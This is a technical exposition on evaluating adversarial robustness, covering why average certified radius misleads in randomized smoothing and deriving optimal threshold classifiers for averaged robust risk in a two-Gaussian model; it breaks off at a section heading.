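A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter a classifier's output on a given input. Randomized smoothing, a common way of obtaining certificates, passes many noisy copies of an input to a base network and outputs the label with the most votes. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the base network assigns the winning label to a noisy copy with probability u > 1/2, then no change with ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(u) can alter the output, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to error, and it counts as zero when the output is wrong.

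The average certified radius, or ACR, is its mean over a test set. Certified accuracy at ε is the proportion of examples that are correct with a certified radius of at least ε. As *MACER* (2020) notes, the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius equals the ACR:

ACR = ∫ (certified accuracy at ε) dε, over all ε ≥ 0.

If the integral had a finite upper limit a, dividing it by a would give one minus a uniformly averaged risk, computed with certified distances instead of true ones. Without a finite limit, the integral weights all radii equally, however large, as the mean distance to error does, so no Q corresponds to it.

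*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) proves that a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. With K classes, a classifier that always outputs the most common label is right on at least 1/K of the examples. It also labels every noisy copy of those examples correctly, so u = 1 and the true certified radius is infinite. The measured radius is finite only because a finite sample of N noisy copies cannot establish that u is exactly 1. At confidence level 1 − α, the largest radius that N copies can certify is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), about 3.8σ for the usual N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. In practice, the ACR is therefore proportional to an average over [0, 3.8σ], a range whose upper end depends on the noise level and the amount of computation used in the evaluation, not on any threat.

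Sun and colleagues give a toy example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. They compare a constant classifier with one that is right on every input with a vote share of 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at N = 50 (0.565 against 0.544), a slightly lower ACR at N = 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher ACR again at N = 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and at every larger N.

This reversal comes from the range of radii. With unlimited noisy copies, the useful classifier has a certified radius of 1.28 on every input. If Q is uniform on [0, a], its averaged certified error is zero up to a = 1.28 and 1 − 1.28/a beyond that. The constant classifier's averaged certified error is 0.5 for every a. The useful classifier is therefore better whenever a is below 2.56, but the usual range of 3.8 is well above that.

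The ACR is also very sensitive to inputs that are already easy. Raising an input's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens its radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as much as raising another input's share from 0 to 0.76. An input with a share below one half contributes nothing, even if its share improves slightly. Training methods can therefore raise the ACR by disregarding hard inputs.

To test this, Sun and colleagues built a method that does so deliberately. It starts from ordinary training on noisy copies, discards examples with low vote shares partway through, repeats examples with large certified radii more often, and searches for noise that fools the network on easy inputs. On CIFAR-10, it discarded 9%, 20% and 42% of the training images at the three noise levels and had the highest ACR at each. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement over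 plain noise training that had taken years of research.

The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, in per cent. CAT-RS has the highest ACR of the earlier methods. The two columns of means come from applying the trapezium rule to Sun and colleagues' figures at intervals of 0.25.

| Training method | At radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | Mean over [0, 0.5] | Mean over [0, 1] | ACR |
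|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies only | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 57.4 | 45.9 | 0.562 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 56.6 | 50.6 | 0.757 |
| Discarding hard examples | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 54.6 | 49.5 | 0.760 |

Each method ranks first on one of the three averages. Plain noise training has by far the lowest ACR, but it is the best of the three methods if the perturbation size is uniformly distributed on [0, 0.5].

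Sun and colleagues examined 13 papers on randomized smoothing published at major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them customised the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius without being more accurate at every radius. Sun and colleagues accept that newer methods are better at large radii, but object to summarising the whole curve of certified accuracy against radius by the area under it.

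They propose two replacements. When everyone certifies with the same N and α, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. When these settings vary, researchers should report the distribution of vote shares, estimated with a large N. Readers can then use that distribution to calculate certified accuracy under other settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a vote share of 0.81, which their own model reaches on 31.6% of test images. One model counts as better than another only if it has more examples above every vote share from one half upwards, so many pairs of models cannot be ranked.

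Another remedy keeps a single number but gives less weight to large radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies how much certified accuracy drops when N is small, and averages over required vote shares spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A required share p corresponds to the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), so Q is the distribution of the absolute value of a mean-zero normal variable with standard deviation σ. Its mean radius is about 0.8σ, and fewer than 5% of radii exceed 2σ. In the toy example with unlimited copies, the useful classifier scores 0.8 and the constant one 0.5.

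### The older mean-distance measure

The ACR resembles the measure that Fawzi and colleagues use in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, which is the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. That measure ignores true labels, so a misclassified example 2 units from the decision boundary adds 2 to its sum but 0 to the ACR's. They note that a constant classifier is robust but inaccurate, and exclude such classifiers from their analysis.

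Their measure can reward errors even when no classifier is constant. For balanced classes and linear rules through the origin, they prove that the mean smallest perturbation is at most

½ ‖difference of class means‖ + 2M × (clean risk),

where M is the largest ℓ2 norm of any input. The limit rises with the error rate, so they recommend comparing robustness between classifiers with similar clean risk. R(f, Q) needs no such condition, because an error has the maximum penalty of 1 and no amount of distance on other examples can earn a penalty below 0.

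### Choosing a range and reporting the curve

These cases suggest that Q should have a bounded range, or at least thin tails, and that the evaluator should choose Q before looking at the classifiers. The distance between classes gives a rough upper limit on the radii. In Fawzi and colleagues' experiment on images of the digits 4 and 5, the mean distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. The mean smallest perturbation was 0.08 for a linear classifier and 0.32 for the most robust classifier. Radii near 0.72 would make little sense in Q, because changes of that size can turn one digit into the other. In the Gaussian model, the corresponding limit is m.

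The range must also be the same for every classifier. Scionis and colleagues compare attacks by integrating robust accuracy up to the radius at which it reaches zero for the model under attack. This works for ranking attacks on one model, but using it to rank models would give each model a different Q. A constant classifier would have no endpoint, because its robust accuracy never reaches zero.

Within the range, the weights should follow from a stated threat, such as a cost per unit of change or an estimate of how often attackers can make changes of each size, and the threat must specify a norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proves that for a linear classifier, switching between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ only stretches or compresses the curve of robust risk against radius, so rescaling Q by the same factor leaves the averaged risk unchanged. That factor differs between classifiers, and Risse and colleagues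 show that two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in one norm but not in another. With a curved boundary, even the shape of the curve can change. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* gives an example with a parabola and a set of points all at ℓ2 distance 1 from it. Robust risk jumps from 0 to 1 at radius 1 under ℓ2 attacks but rises in steps under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks.

Reasonable people will choose different weights, so an evaluator should publish the whole curve beside the average. A reader who expects a different attacker can then check whether another Q changes the ranking of the classifiers. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that twelve reported results at a single radius, five at a handful of radii, and only five over the full range.

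## Why linear classifiers suffice for two round Gaussian classes

At any single radius below m, Theorem 4.1 gives a threshold rule that no other classifier beats. In Appendix A.2 of their paper, Dobriban and colleagues show that a threshold rule is also best for an average over radii in the two-Gaussian model under ℓ2 attacks. This needs a separate proof because the best threshold changes with the radius. No single threshold is best at every radius, so a curved boundary that was second best at each one could have had a lower average risk. The proof takes only a few lines because it relies almost entirely on Lemma 4.2, which they had already used to prove Theorem 4.1.

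### Two meanings of "admissible"

The appendix concludes that linear classifiers are "admissible" for R(f, Q). Dobriban and colleagues apply the word to the whole class, meaning that nothing is lost by searching only within it. They use it the same way for data in which some coordinates are always zero, where they call classifiers that ignore those coordinates admissible and explain that "we can restrict to" them. In decision theory, the word instead describes a single rule, which is admissible if no other rule is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The states here would be the radii.

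A class can be admissible in their sense and still contain rules that are inadmissible in the decision-theoretic sense. In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2), the rule with threshold −1 is linear, but the rule with threshold 0.693 has lower risk at every radius below 1. To separate the two meanings, we use "linear classifiers suffice" to mean that for every classifier, some linear classifier has equal or lower risk on the objective, and "undominated" to mean admissible in the decision-theoretic sense.

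### Half-spaces grow least

Let A and B be the sets of inputs that f labels +1 and −1, A^ε and B^ε the same sets expanded by ε on all sides, and P₊ and P₋ probabilities under the positive and negative class. In this notation,

R(f, ε) = π P₊(B^ε) + (1 − π) P₋(A^ε).

A good classifier therefore needs a region B that has little probability under the positive class and gains little probability when it expands by ε. It also needs a region A with the same properties under the negative class.

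The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality identifies the sets that gain least. Sudakov and Tsirelson proved it in 1974, and Borell did so independently in 1975. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, the older inequality for areas in the plane singles out discs, whereas the Gaussian version measures sets by probability instead of area and singles out half-spaces. If S has probability Φ(z) under a normal distribution with identity covariance, then

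P(S^ε) ≥ Φ(z + ε) for every ε ≥ 0,

with equality when S is a half-space. The table compares three sets that each have probability 20% under the standard normal distribution on a line.

| Set | Total density at its endpoints | Probability after growing by 0.1 | After growing by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below −0.84 | 0.280 | 22.9% | 36.6% |
| Everything beyond ±1.28 | 0.351 | 23.7% | 43.4% |
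| Everything within ±0.25 | 0.773 | 27.6% | 54.9% |

The density at the endpoints is the rate at which a set starts to gain probability. *Quantitative Isoperimetric Inequalities on the Real Line* (De Castro, 2010) uses a sliding argument to show why half-lines have the lowest rate. As an interval slides away from the centre, stretching to keep its probability the same, the total density at its two ends never rises. In the limit, one end goes to infinity, leaving a half-line.

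The inequality for initial rates implies the one for every radius. Let z(r) satisfy P(S^r) = Φ(z(r)). At each r, the enlarged set S^r gains probability at least as fast as a half-space of the same probability, whose rate is φ(z(r)). Since φ is the slope of Φ, z(r) must rise at a rate of at least 1, so z(ε) ≥ z(0) + ε. (This skips some technical points about sets with irregular boundaries.) For a half-space the rate is exactly 1, so a half-space with the same probability as S grows no more than S at any radius. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) states the inequality for all ε ≥ 0, as is needed to average over radii.

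*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) had already used isoperimetry to compare a linear classifier with all others, but the result it relied on covers only sets of probability one half and concerns initial growth rates. When the classes are unequal, the best regions have other probabilities.

### Replacing both regions

Lemma 4.2 states that for every classifier f there is a threshold rule along μ whose clean risk and robust risk are both no higher. The proof builds the threshold rule from two numbers, the clean error rates of f on each class:

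u = P₊(B), the proportion of positives that f misses, and v = P₋(A), the proportion of negatives that it misses.

Replace B by the half-space B′ of inputs with s < b, where s is the coordinate along μ and b is chosen so that P₊(B′) = u. Since s has mean m for positive examples, b = m + Φ⁻¹(u). Similarly, replace A by the half-space A′ of inputs with s ≥ a, where a = −m − Φ⁻¹(v), so that P₋(A′) = v. By the isoperimetric inequality, at every ε,

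P₊(B′^ε) ≤ P₊(B^ε) and P₋(A′^ε) ≤ P₋(A^ε).

Unlike A and B, the half-spaces A′ and B′ may not partition the inputs. If a were larger than b, inputs with s between b and a would lie in neither half-space and would have no label. Labelling them would enlarge one of the half-spaces and could undo the gain. The isoperimetric inequality cannot rule out a > b, because it applies to one class at a time.

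Here Dobriban and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the set with the highest probability under one distribution among all sets with a given probability under another. It is the set where the first density divided by the second is largest. For the two Gaussian classes, the negative density divided by the positive density is e^(−2ms), which falls as s rises. The half-space B′ therefore has the highest P₋ among sets with P₊ equal to u.

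We can check this directly. B and B′ have the same probability under P₊, so the part of B′ outside B has the same P₊ as the part of B outside B′. In the part of B′ outside B, s is below b and the ratio exceeds e^(−2mb). In the part of B outside B′, s is at least b and the ratio is at most e^(−2mb). Swapping one part for the other can therefore only raise P₋, which gives

P₋(B′) ≥ P₋(B) = 1 − v = 1 − P₋(A′).

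The probabilities of A′ and B′ under the negative class sum to at least 1. Since the two half-spaces face in opposite directions along the same line, there is no gap between them, so a ≤ b.

Let t be any threshold from a to b, and let the threshold rule assign +1 when s ≥ t. The region it labels +1 lies inside A′, and the region it labels −1 lies inside B′. When one set lies inside another, its enlargement by any given amount lies inside the other's, so R(t, ε) ≤ R(f, ε).

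The half-spaces have to lie along μ because of the Neyman–Pearson step. Half-spaces of equal probability grow equally fast whatever their direction, so isoperimetry alone would allow any direction. Only along μ does matching the error rates guarantee that A′ and B′ meet. (The published proof first reduces the problem to one dimension, but the isoperimetric inequality holds in any number of dimensions, so the argument above needs no reduction.)

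In the running case, consider a classifier that assigns +1 only when s is between 0.5 and 2.5. It misclassifies u = 37.5% of positives and v = 6.7% of negatives. The construction gives b = 0.682 and a = 0.502, and every threshold between them does at least as well as the interval rule. The threshold 0.6 has a clean risk of 0.113, against 0.128 for the interval rule, and a robust risk at radius 0.5 of 0.216, against 0.259. Most of the difference at radius 0.5 comes from the upper boundary at 2.5. It lets the attacker cause additional errors by pushing positive examples above 2.5, and it prevents almost no errors on negative examples because so few of them lie that far out.

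### From one radius to every average

Lemma 4.2 mentions only the clean risk and the risk at one radius. But a and b depend only on m and the clean error rates u and v, so the same threshold t works at every radius. Dobriban and colleagues base their extension on this observation. If R(t, ε) ≤ R(f, ε) for every ε, taking the mean over ε gives

R(t, Q) = E[ R(t, ε) ] ≤ E[ R(f, ε) ] = R(f, Q).

Linear classifiers therefore suffice for every radius distribution. A replacement that had to change with ε would have proved nothing about averages.

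The same inequality applies to several of the other objectives described earlier. Replacing f by the threshold rule cannot increase the largest regret over a range of radii or reduce the mean distance to error. It also cannot increase the worst error under a transport budget measured in ℓ2 distance, because the radii appear in the duality formula only through uniformly averaged robust risks, and the replacement increases none of these.

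The proof does not use π either, because the threshold rule is at least as good on each class separately. Linear classifiers would therefore still suffice if the risk weighted errors on positive examples ten times as heavily as errors on negative ones, or if the perturbation radius had a different distribution for each class.

The proof requires two normal distributions with the same round shape, and attacks measured in the ℓ2 norm. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the isoperimetric inequality to some other covariances and norms, but the Neyman–Pearson step may then require a different direction.

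### Radii of m and above

Dobriban and colleagues state their extension for a Q that lies entirely below m. The comparison between f and its replacement does not need this condition, because the isoperimetric inequality holds for every ε ≥ 0 and the Neyman–Pearson step does not involve ε. So linear classifiers still suffice when some attackers can move an example further than m, provided that constant rules count as linear.

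The proviso is needed when every radius in Q is above m. A constant rule is then best, and without constant rules there would be no best linear classifier, because the risk of a threshold rule would only approach the minimum as the threshold grows. If all radii are at most some r below m, constant rules are unnecessary, because the best threshold at r has lower risk than either constant rule at every radius up to r.

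The condition on Q matters for whether the best threshold is unique. The appendix shows that the average risk over radii below m has a single best threshold, as does the risk at any one such radius (the next section derives the equation for the average). At radii above m, the risk curve has a peak instead of a trough, so an average over radii both below and above m can have several minima.

Suppose the classes are balanced, m = 1, and the radius is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1.5 with probability 2/3. The midpoint threshold then has an averaged risk of 0.514, slightly worse than the 0.5 from always guessing the same label. The lowest averaged risk is 0.494, at thresholds of 1.84 and −1.84. Each threshold gives up most of the accuracy on one class to protect the other, and by symmetry the risk is the same whichever class is protected.

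Frank finds the same boundary for uniqueness at a single radius, in one dimension with balanced classes. Her definition treats two optimal classifiers as equivalent if every classifier between them is also optimal, so differences that never affect the robust risk don't count. In this sense, the optimum is unique if and only if the radius is below m, because both constant rules are optimal once the radius reaches m. At radius m, every threshold has a risk of one half.

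### Which linear rules are undominated

Linear classifiers differ in direction and threshold, and most of them can be discarded without knowing Q. Suppose that every radius from 0 to r matters, where r is below m, and that positives are the minority, so q > 0. The best threshold at radius ε, t\*(ε) = q / (2(m − ε)), then rises continuously from t\*(0) to t\*(r). The undominated linear rules are exactly those with direction μ and a threshold in this range.

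Rules in other directions can be excluded because turning their weights towards μ, with the threshold unchanged, lowers the error on both classes at every radius. Along μ, a threshold below t\*(0) is too low for every radius and one above t\*(r) is too high, so moving it to the nearer of these two values reduces the risk at every radius. This also excludes the constant rules.

The last step is to show that no classifier dominates a threshold t within the range. Such a t equals t\*(ε₀) for some radius ε₀. If a classifier f were at least as good as t at every radius, the replacement argument would give a threshold t′ at least as good as f, and hence as t, at every radius. Since t is the only best threshold at ε₀, t′ must equal t. Then t is also at least as good as f at every radius, so f does not dominate t.

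In the running example with r = 0.5, the undominated thresholds run from 0.693 to 1.386. Every choice of Q on [0, 0.5] has its best threshold in that interval. As r approaches m, the upper end of the interval goes to infinity. With balanced classes, the interval shrinks to the single threshold 0.

Nonlinear classifiers add nothing to the list. *Sharp dimension free quantitative estimates for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* (Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin, 2014) credits Carlen and Kerce with proving that, among sets of equal Gaussian probability, only half-spaces have the smallest boundary. So a classifier whose regions are not half-spaces, ignoring differences of probability zero, has strictly higher risk than its linear replacement at every positive radius.

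### How close to linear a near-optimal classifier must be

A classifier could still be far from linear and nearly optimal. Theorem 4.3 of Dobriban and colleagues addresses this possibility for one-dimensional data. It applies when the classifier's regions A and B are unions of intervals, all finite endpoints lie in [−M, M], and ε is less than half the width of every interval.

Let D_B be the smallest probability, under the positive class, of the set of inputs on which B and some half-line disagree. Let D_A be the corresponding probability for A under the negative class. Both are zero for a threshold rule. The theorem states that

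R(f, ε) ≥ (clean Bayes risk) + kτ [ π D_B² + (1 − π) D_A² ],

where τ = ε exp(−(M + m)ε − ε²/2) and k is a positive constant that does not depend on the problem.

The proof starts with the strip of width ε that an attack adds at each endpoint. A class density cannot fall very fast within [−M, M], so the strip has probability at least τ times the density at the endpoint. The width condition keeps the strips from overlapping, so their probabilities add. Robust risk is therefore at least the clean risk plus τ times the total density at the endpoints, weighted by class. A stability result by Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli shows that a set far from every half-line has noticeably more total density at its endpoints than a half-line of the same probability.

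Dobriban and colleagues conclude that a classifier whose robust risk is close to the Bayes risk must be close to a half-line. The comparison with the clean Bayes risk is a weakness, because at a fixed radius even the best robust classifier has a robust risk well above it. In the running example, the gap is 0.074 at radius 0.5. The proof also discards the density at the endpoints of half-lines themselves, which would have accounted for part of this gap.

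A later stability result by Barchiesi and colleagues gives an explicit value for k. For a set of probability Φ(z), they bound the squared disagreement with a half-space by 48√(2π)(1 + z²)e^(−z²/2) times the excess boundary. Their measure of the boundary is √(2π) times the density used here, so the factor becomes 96π(1 + z²)e^(−z²/2). This is largest at z = 1, where it is about 366, so k = 1/366 is valid.

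With M = 2 in the running example, τ is 0.098. D_A and D_B are at most one half, so the added term is at most 0.098/(4 × 366), or about 0.00007. Theorem 4.1 already shows that every classifier is at least 0.074 above the Bayes risk. The constant is not the best possible, but at this radius k would have to be larger than 3 for Theorem 4.3 to exclude any classifier that Theorem 4.1 does not.

The replacement argument gives a more useful comparison, with the lowest robust risk R\*(ε) instead of the Bayes risk. The half-spaces A′ and B′ have enlarged probabilities Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + ε) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε), and the threshold rule built from them does at least as well as these imply. Hence

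R(f, ε) − R\*(ε) ≥ π [ P₊(B^ε) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε) ] + (1 − π) [ P₋(A^ε) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + ε) ].

Each bracket measures how much more a region grows than a half-space with the same error rate. The bound holds in any dimension and has no unknown constant. For the classifier that assigns +1 between 0.5 and 2.5, the right-hand side is 0.018 at radius 0.5. The actual excess is 0.072, because the bound leaves out the excess caused by unsuitable error rates u and v.

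### What this implies for deep networks

Dobriban and colleagues read Theorem 4.3 as evidence that the flexibility of deep networks brings no clear benefit in this setting. This already follows from Lemma 4.2 for exact optimality, because the lemma covers every classifier, including any network. Theorem 4.3 supports a much narrower claim about near-optimality.

Theorem 4.3 applies to a single input dimension, whereas networks typically take thousands of inputs. The stability result behind it has a version for higher dimensions, but according to Barchiesi and colleagues, the method of proof makes its constant deteriorate at least exponentially with the dimension. Their own result removes this dependence. Extending the theorem would still require a new way to bound how much probability an attack adds along a curved boundary, where the strips are no longer simple intervals.

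The width condition also excludes classifiers with small pockets of the wrong label, which are one way a network might fail. Frank proves that in one dimension every optimal robust classifier is equivalent to one whose intervals are all longer than 2ε, so imposing the condition there does not change the optimal robust risk. A nearly optimal classifier may have narrower intervals.

Even where the theorem applies, "close to a half-line" means close in probability, so a network's boundary can be very irregular where data rarely occur and still count as nearly linear. The theorem also does not show that flexible models do worse. A network can represent the best threshold rule exactly, but whether training would find that rule depends on the loss and the amount of data.

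## The optimal threshold, worked through

Threshold rules along μ suffice in the two-Gaussian model, so minimising the averaged robust risk only requires choosing the threshold t. For a single radius ε, the best t is q / (2(m − ε)). Dobriban and colleagues point out that there is generally no such formula for an average over radii. The best t still solves an equation, which takes a few lines to derive.

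### The threshold equation

Suppose every radius in Q is below m. Write k = m − ε for the distance that remains between each class centre and the midpoint once the attacker has moved the class inwards by ε. Averaging the earlier risk formula over Q gives

R(t, Q) = E[ π Φ(t − k) + (1 − π) Φ(−t − k) ].

Differentiate with respect to t. (The derivative inside the mean is bounded, so we can take it before averaging.)

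R′(t, Q) = E[ π φ(t − k) − (1 − π) φ(t + k) ].

The first term is the rate at which a rising threshold loses positive examples, and the second is the rate at which it saves negative ones. Expanding the squares in the normal density gives φ(t − k) = φ(t) exp(−k²/2) exp(tk), and φ(t + k) is the same with exp(−tk) at the end. Hence R′(t, Q) = φ(t) a(t), where

a(t) = E{ exp(−k²/2) [ π exp(tk) − (1 − π) exp(−tk) ] }.

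The factor φ(t) is never zero, so the best threshold must satisfy a(t) = 0.

Appendix A.2 first gives this equation with a plus sign between the two exponentials. That must be a misprint, because a mean of positive terms cannot be zero, and the derivation a few lines later has the minus sign. The copy of the 2023 journal version that Dobriban and colleagues deposited with the US National Science Foundation corrects a different mistake in the derivative but still has the plus sign.

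### Why there is exactly one solution

The slope of a(t) is

a′(t) = E{ k exp(−k²/2) [ π exp(tk) + (1 − π) exp(−tk) ] },

which is positive because every k is positive. As t grows, the term with exp(tk) increases without limit while the other stays below 1 − π, so a(t) tends to plus infinity. By the same argument with the signs exchanged, it tends to minus infinity as t falls. It therefore crosses zero once. Since R′(t, Q) has the same sign as a(t), the averaged risk falls up to that point and rises after it.

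This does not follow merely from the fact that each radius has one best threshold. Two curves that each have a single dip, in different places, can add up to a curve with two dips. Here that cannot happen, because the derivatives at all radii share the factor φ(t), and what remains after dividing by it increases with t at every radius. (For radii above m, k is negative and the second part fails.)

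A change of notation makes the equation easier to read. Since q is the log-odds against the positive class, the bracket in a(t) is proportional to sinh(tk − q/2), where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 is the hyperbolic sine. The equation becomes

E[ exp(−k²/2) sinh(tk − q/2) ] = 0.

The hyperbolic sine has the same sign as its argument. Each radius therefore contributes a positive amount if t is above its best threshold and a negative amount if t is below it. These contributions cancel at the solution, so it lies between the lowest and highest single-radius thresholds. We can find it by repeatedly halving that interval and keeping the half where a(t) changes sign.

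### Two equally likely radii

In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2), let the radius be 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. This is the objective R(f, 0) + λR(f, 0.5) with λ = 1. The two values of k are 1 and 0.5, and q/2 = 0.693, so the equation is

0.607 sinh(t − 0.693) + 0.882 sinh(0.5t − 0.693) = 0.

At t = 0.693 the first term is zero and the second is negative. At t = 1.386 the second term is zero and the first is positive. The solution between these two values is t ≈ 0.984.

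This rule has a clean risk of 0.118 and a robust risk of 0.192 at radius 0.5, for an average of 0.155. Without an attack, it misses 49% of positive examples, compared with 38% for the rule that minimizes clean risk and 65% for the rule that minimizes robust risk at radius 0.5. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would increase the clean risk by about 0.00035 and reduce the robust risk by the same amount.

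### A uniform range of radii

Now let the radius be uniform on [0, 0.5], so that k is uniform on [0.5, 1]. It is simplest to go back to the form with densities, because the integral of a normal density is a difference of two values of Φ. Setting R′(t, Q) to zero gives

0.2 [ Φ(t − 0.5) − Φ(t − 1) ] = 0.8 [ Φ(t + 1) − Φ(t + 0.5) ].

At t = 0.944, both sides are about 0.0387. This rule has a clean risk of 0.116, a robust risk of 0.194 at radius 0.5, and a robust risk of 0.153 averaged over the range.

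The next table compares the two solutions with some simpler choices. The last row is for a designer who learns ε first and then uses the best threshold for it.

| Rule | Threshold | Clean risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.5 | Average, radii 0 and 0.5 | Average, uniform on [0, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best with no attacker | 0.693 | 0.112 | 0.208 | 0.1603 | 0.1568 |
| Best at the mean radius, 0.25 | 0.924 | 0.116 | 0.195 | 0.1552 | 0.1527 |
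| Best for the uniform average | 0.944 | 0.116 | 0.194 | 0.1550 | 0.1527 |
| Best for the two-radius average | 0.984 | 0.118 | 0.192 | 0.1550 | 0.1528 |
| Best at radius 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.1615 | 0.1609 |
| Radius known in advance | varies | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.1491 | 0.1507 |

The averaged risk is very flat near its minimum. Setting the threshold for the mean radius, instead of solving the equation, raises the two-radius average by only 0.0002 and the uniform average by about a tenth of that. Setting it for either end of the range raises the risk noticeably more.

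### Effective radius

Each of these solutions is also the best threshold at some single radius. To find that radius, set t equal to q / (2(m − ε)) and solve for ε. The result is the effective radius of Q:

effective radius = m − q / (2t).

It is 0.295 for the two-radius average and 0.265 for the uniform one, although both distributions have a mean radius of 0.25.

The effective radius always lies within the range of Q, because t lies between the lowest and highest single-radius thresholds. In this model, any classifier that averaging yields could also be obtained with one well-chosen radius, so the averaged objective is a way of choosing that radius. For example, an existing method for a fixed radius could be run at 0.295 to obtain the rule that minimises the two-radius average.

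That rule still has different values under the two objectives. Its robust risk is 0.159 at radius 0.295 and 0.155 when averaged over radii 0 and 0.5.

The effective radius exceeds the mean here because of the factor exp(−k²/2), which is larger for larger radii. A stronger attacker brings the two classes closer together, so more examples lie where a small move of the threshold changes the outcome, and that radius has more say in where the threshold goes. If the arguments of sinh are small, we can replace sinh z by z, and the effective radius becomes a weighted mean:

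effective radius ≈ E[ ε exp(−(m − ε)²/2) ] / E[ exp(−(m − ε)²/2) ].

For the two radii, the weights are 0.607 and 0.882, so the approximation gives an effective radius of 0.296, compared with the exact value of 0.295. For the uniform distribution, the approximation matches the exact value to three decimal places. Lowering the effective radius of the two-radius average to 0.25 would require reducing the probability of radius 0.5 from 50% to 41%.

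The approximation gets worse as the positive class gets rarer, because t grows and sinh z rises much faster than z. Suppose the radius is 0.5 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.45. If one example in five is positive, the effective radius is 0.463. If one in a thousand is positive, it is 0.423, below the mean. As the imbalance becomes extreme, the largest and smallest values of k dominate the equation whatever their probabilities, and the effective radius tends to the midpoint of the range, here 0.25.

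The effective radius therefore depends on the class proportions and m as well as Q, so a designer cannot assume that the radius worked out for one problem will apply to another.

### Other ways to reach the same threshold

The optimal rules differ only in their threshold, so any adjustment that moves the threshold can reproduce them. One is to assume that negatives outnumber positives by more than the true 4 to 1. The Bayes classifier has threshold 0.984 if the assumed ratio is about 7.2 to 1. Matching the threshold for the uniform average takes a ratio of 6.6 to 1.

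Another is to add noise to the training inputs. With normal noise of standard deviation τ in every coordinate, each class has variance 1 + τ², and the Bayes threshold for the noisy data is q(1 + τ²) / (2m). This equals the robust threshold q / (2(m − ε)) when

τ² = ε / (m − ε).

At the effective radius of 0.295, τ is about 0.65. Dobriban and colleagues give a larger value, τ² = m²/(m − ε)² − 1, which makes τ about 1.01 here. Their value makes the lowest error rate on noisy inputs equal to the lowest robust risk at ε. However, a rule trained with that much noise and then applied to inputs without noise has a threshold of 1.40, well above the 0.984 that minimises the average. They warn that the noise level needs very careful tuning.

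### The cost of not knowing the radius

Averaged over the two radii, the best single threshold has a robust risk of 0.155, while the lower bound for a designer who learns the radius first is 0.149. Not knowing the radius therefore adds 0.0058 to the risk, or about six errors per thousand examples. This difference is also the lowest mean regret that any classifier can achieve.

This cost is small because, for each radius, regret is zero at the best threshold and near it grows only with the square of the distance from it. A threshold of 0.984 is 0.29 too high for radius 0 and 0.40 too low for radius 0.5, yet the regrets are only 0.0056 and 0.0061. The cost should therefore be roughly proportional to the variance of the radius. A uniform distribution on [0, 0.5] has one third of the variance of the two-point distribution, and its cost is 0.0019, almost exactly one third as large.

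### Balanced and very unequal classes

With balanced classes q is zero, and the threshold equation reduces to

E[ exp(−k²/2) sinh(tk) ] = 0.

Every term has the same sign as t, so t = 0 is the only solution for any Q. The effective radius is undefined because every radius below m gives the same rule. Q still affects the risk, which is E[Φ(−k)], or 0.234 for the two equally likely radii.

The table shows how the solution for those two radii changes as positives become rarer, with m = 1 throughout.

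| Proportion of positives | Best threshold | Effective radius | Averaged risk | Averaged risk, radius known | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | undefined | 0.2336 | 0.2336 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.288 | 0.296 | 0.2251 | 0.2241 | 0.0010 |
| 20% | 0.984 | 0.295 | 0.1550 | 0.1491 | 0.0058 |
| 5% | 2.081 | 0.293 | 0.0479 | 0.0452 | 0.0027 |

The threshold moves a lot while the effective radius barely changes. The added risk first rises because the best thresholds for the two radii move apart. It then falls because always predicting −1 already limits the risk to the proportion of positives.

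At 5% positives, the rule with the lowest average risk has a robust risk of 0.0518 at radius 0.5, slightly worse than the constant rule's 0.05. It makes up for this at radius 0, where its risk is 0.0440. Minimising the average therefore does not guarantee that the classifier beats the constant rules at every radius. A designer who needs that guarantee would have to add it as a constraint, or use the best threshold at the largest radius, which beats both constant rules throughout the range.

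## The frontier between clean and robust risk

Each weight λ in R(f, 0) + λR(f, ε) gives one best threshold and so one pair of risks. Plotting these pairs shows how much clean accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness. Each classifier is a point, with clean risk on the horizontal axis and robust risk at a chosen radius ε on the vertical axis. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable points from which no other classifier can lower one risk without raising the other.

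### What a weighted sum can find

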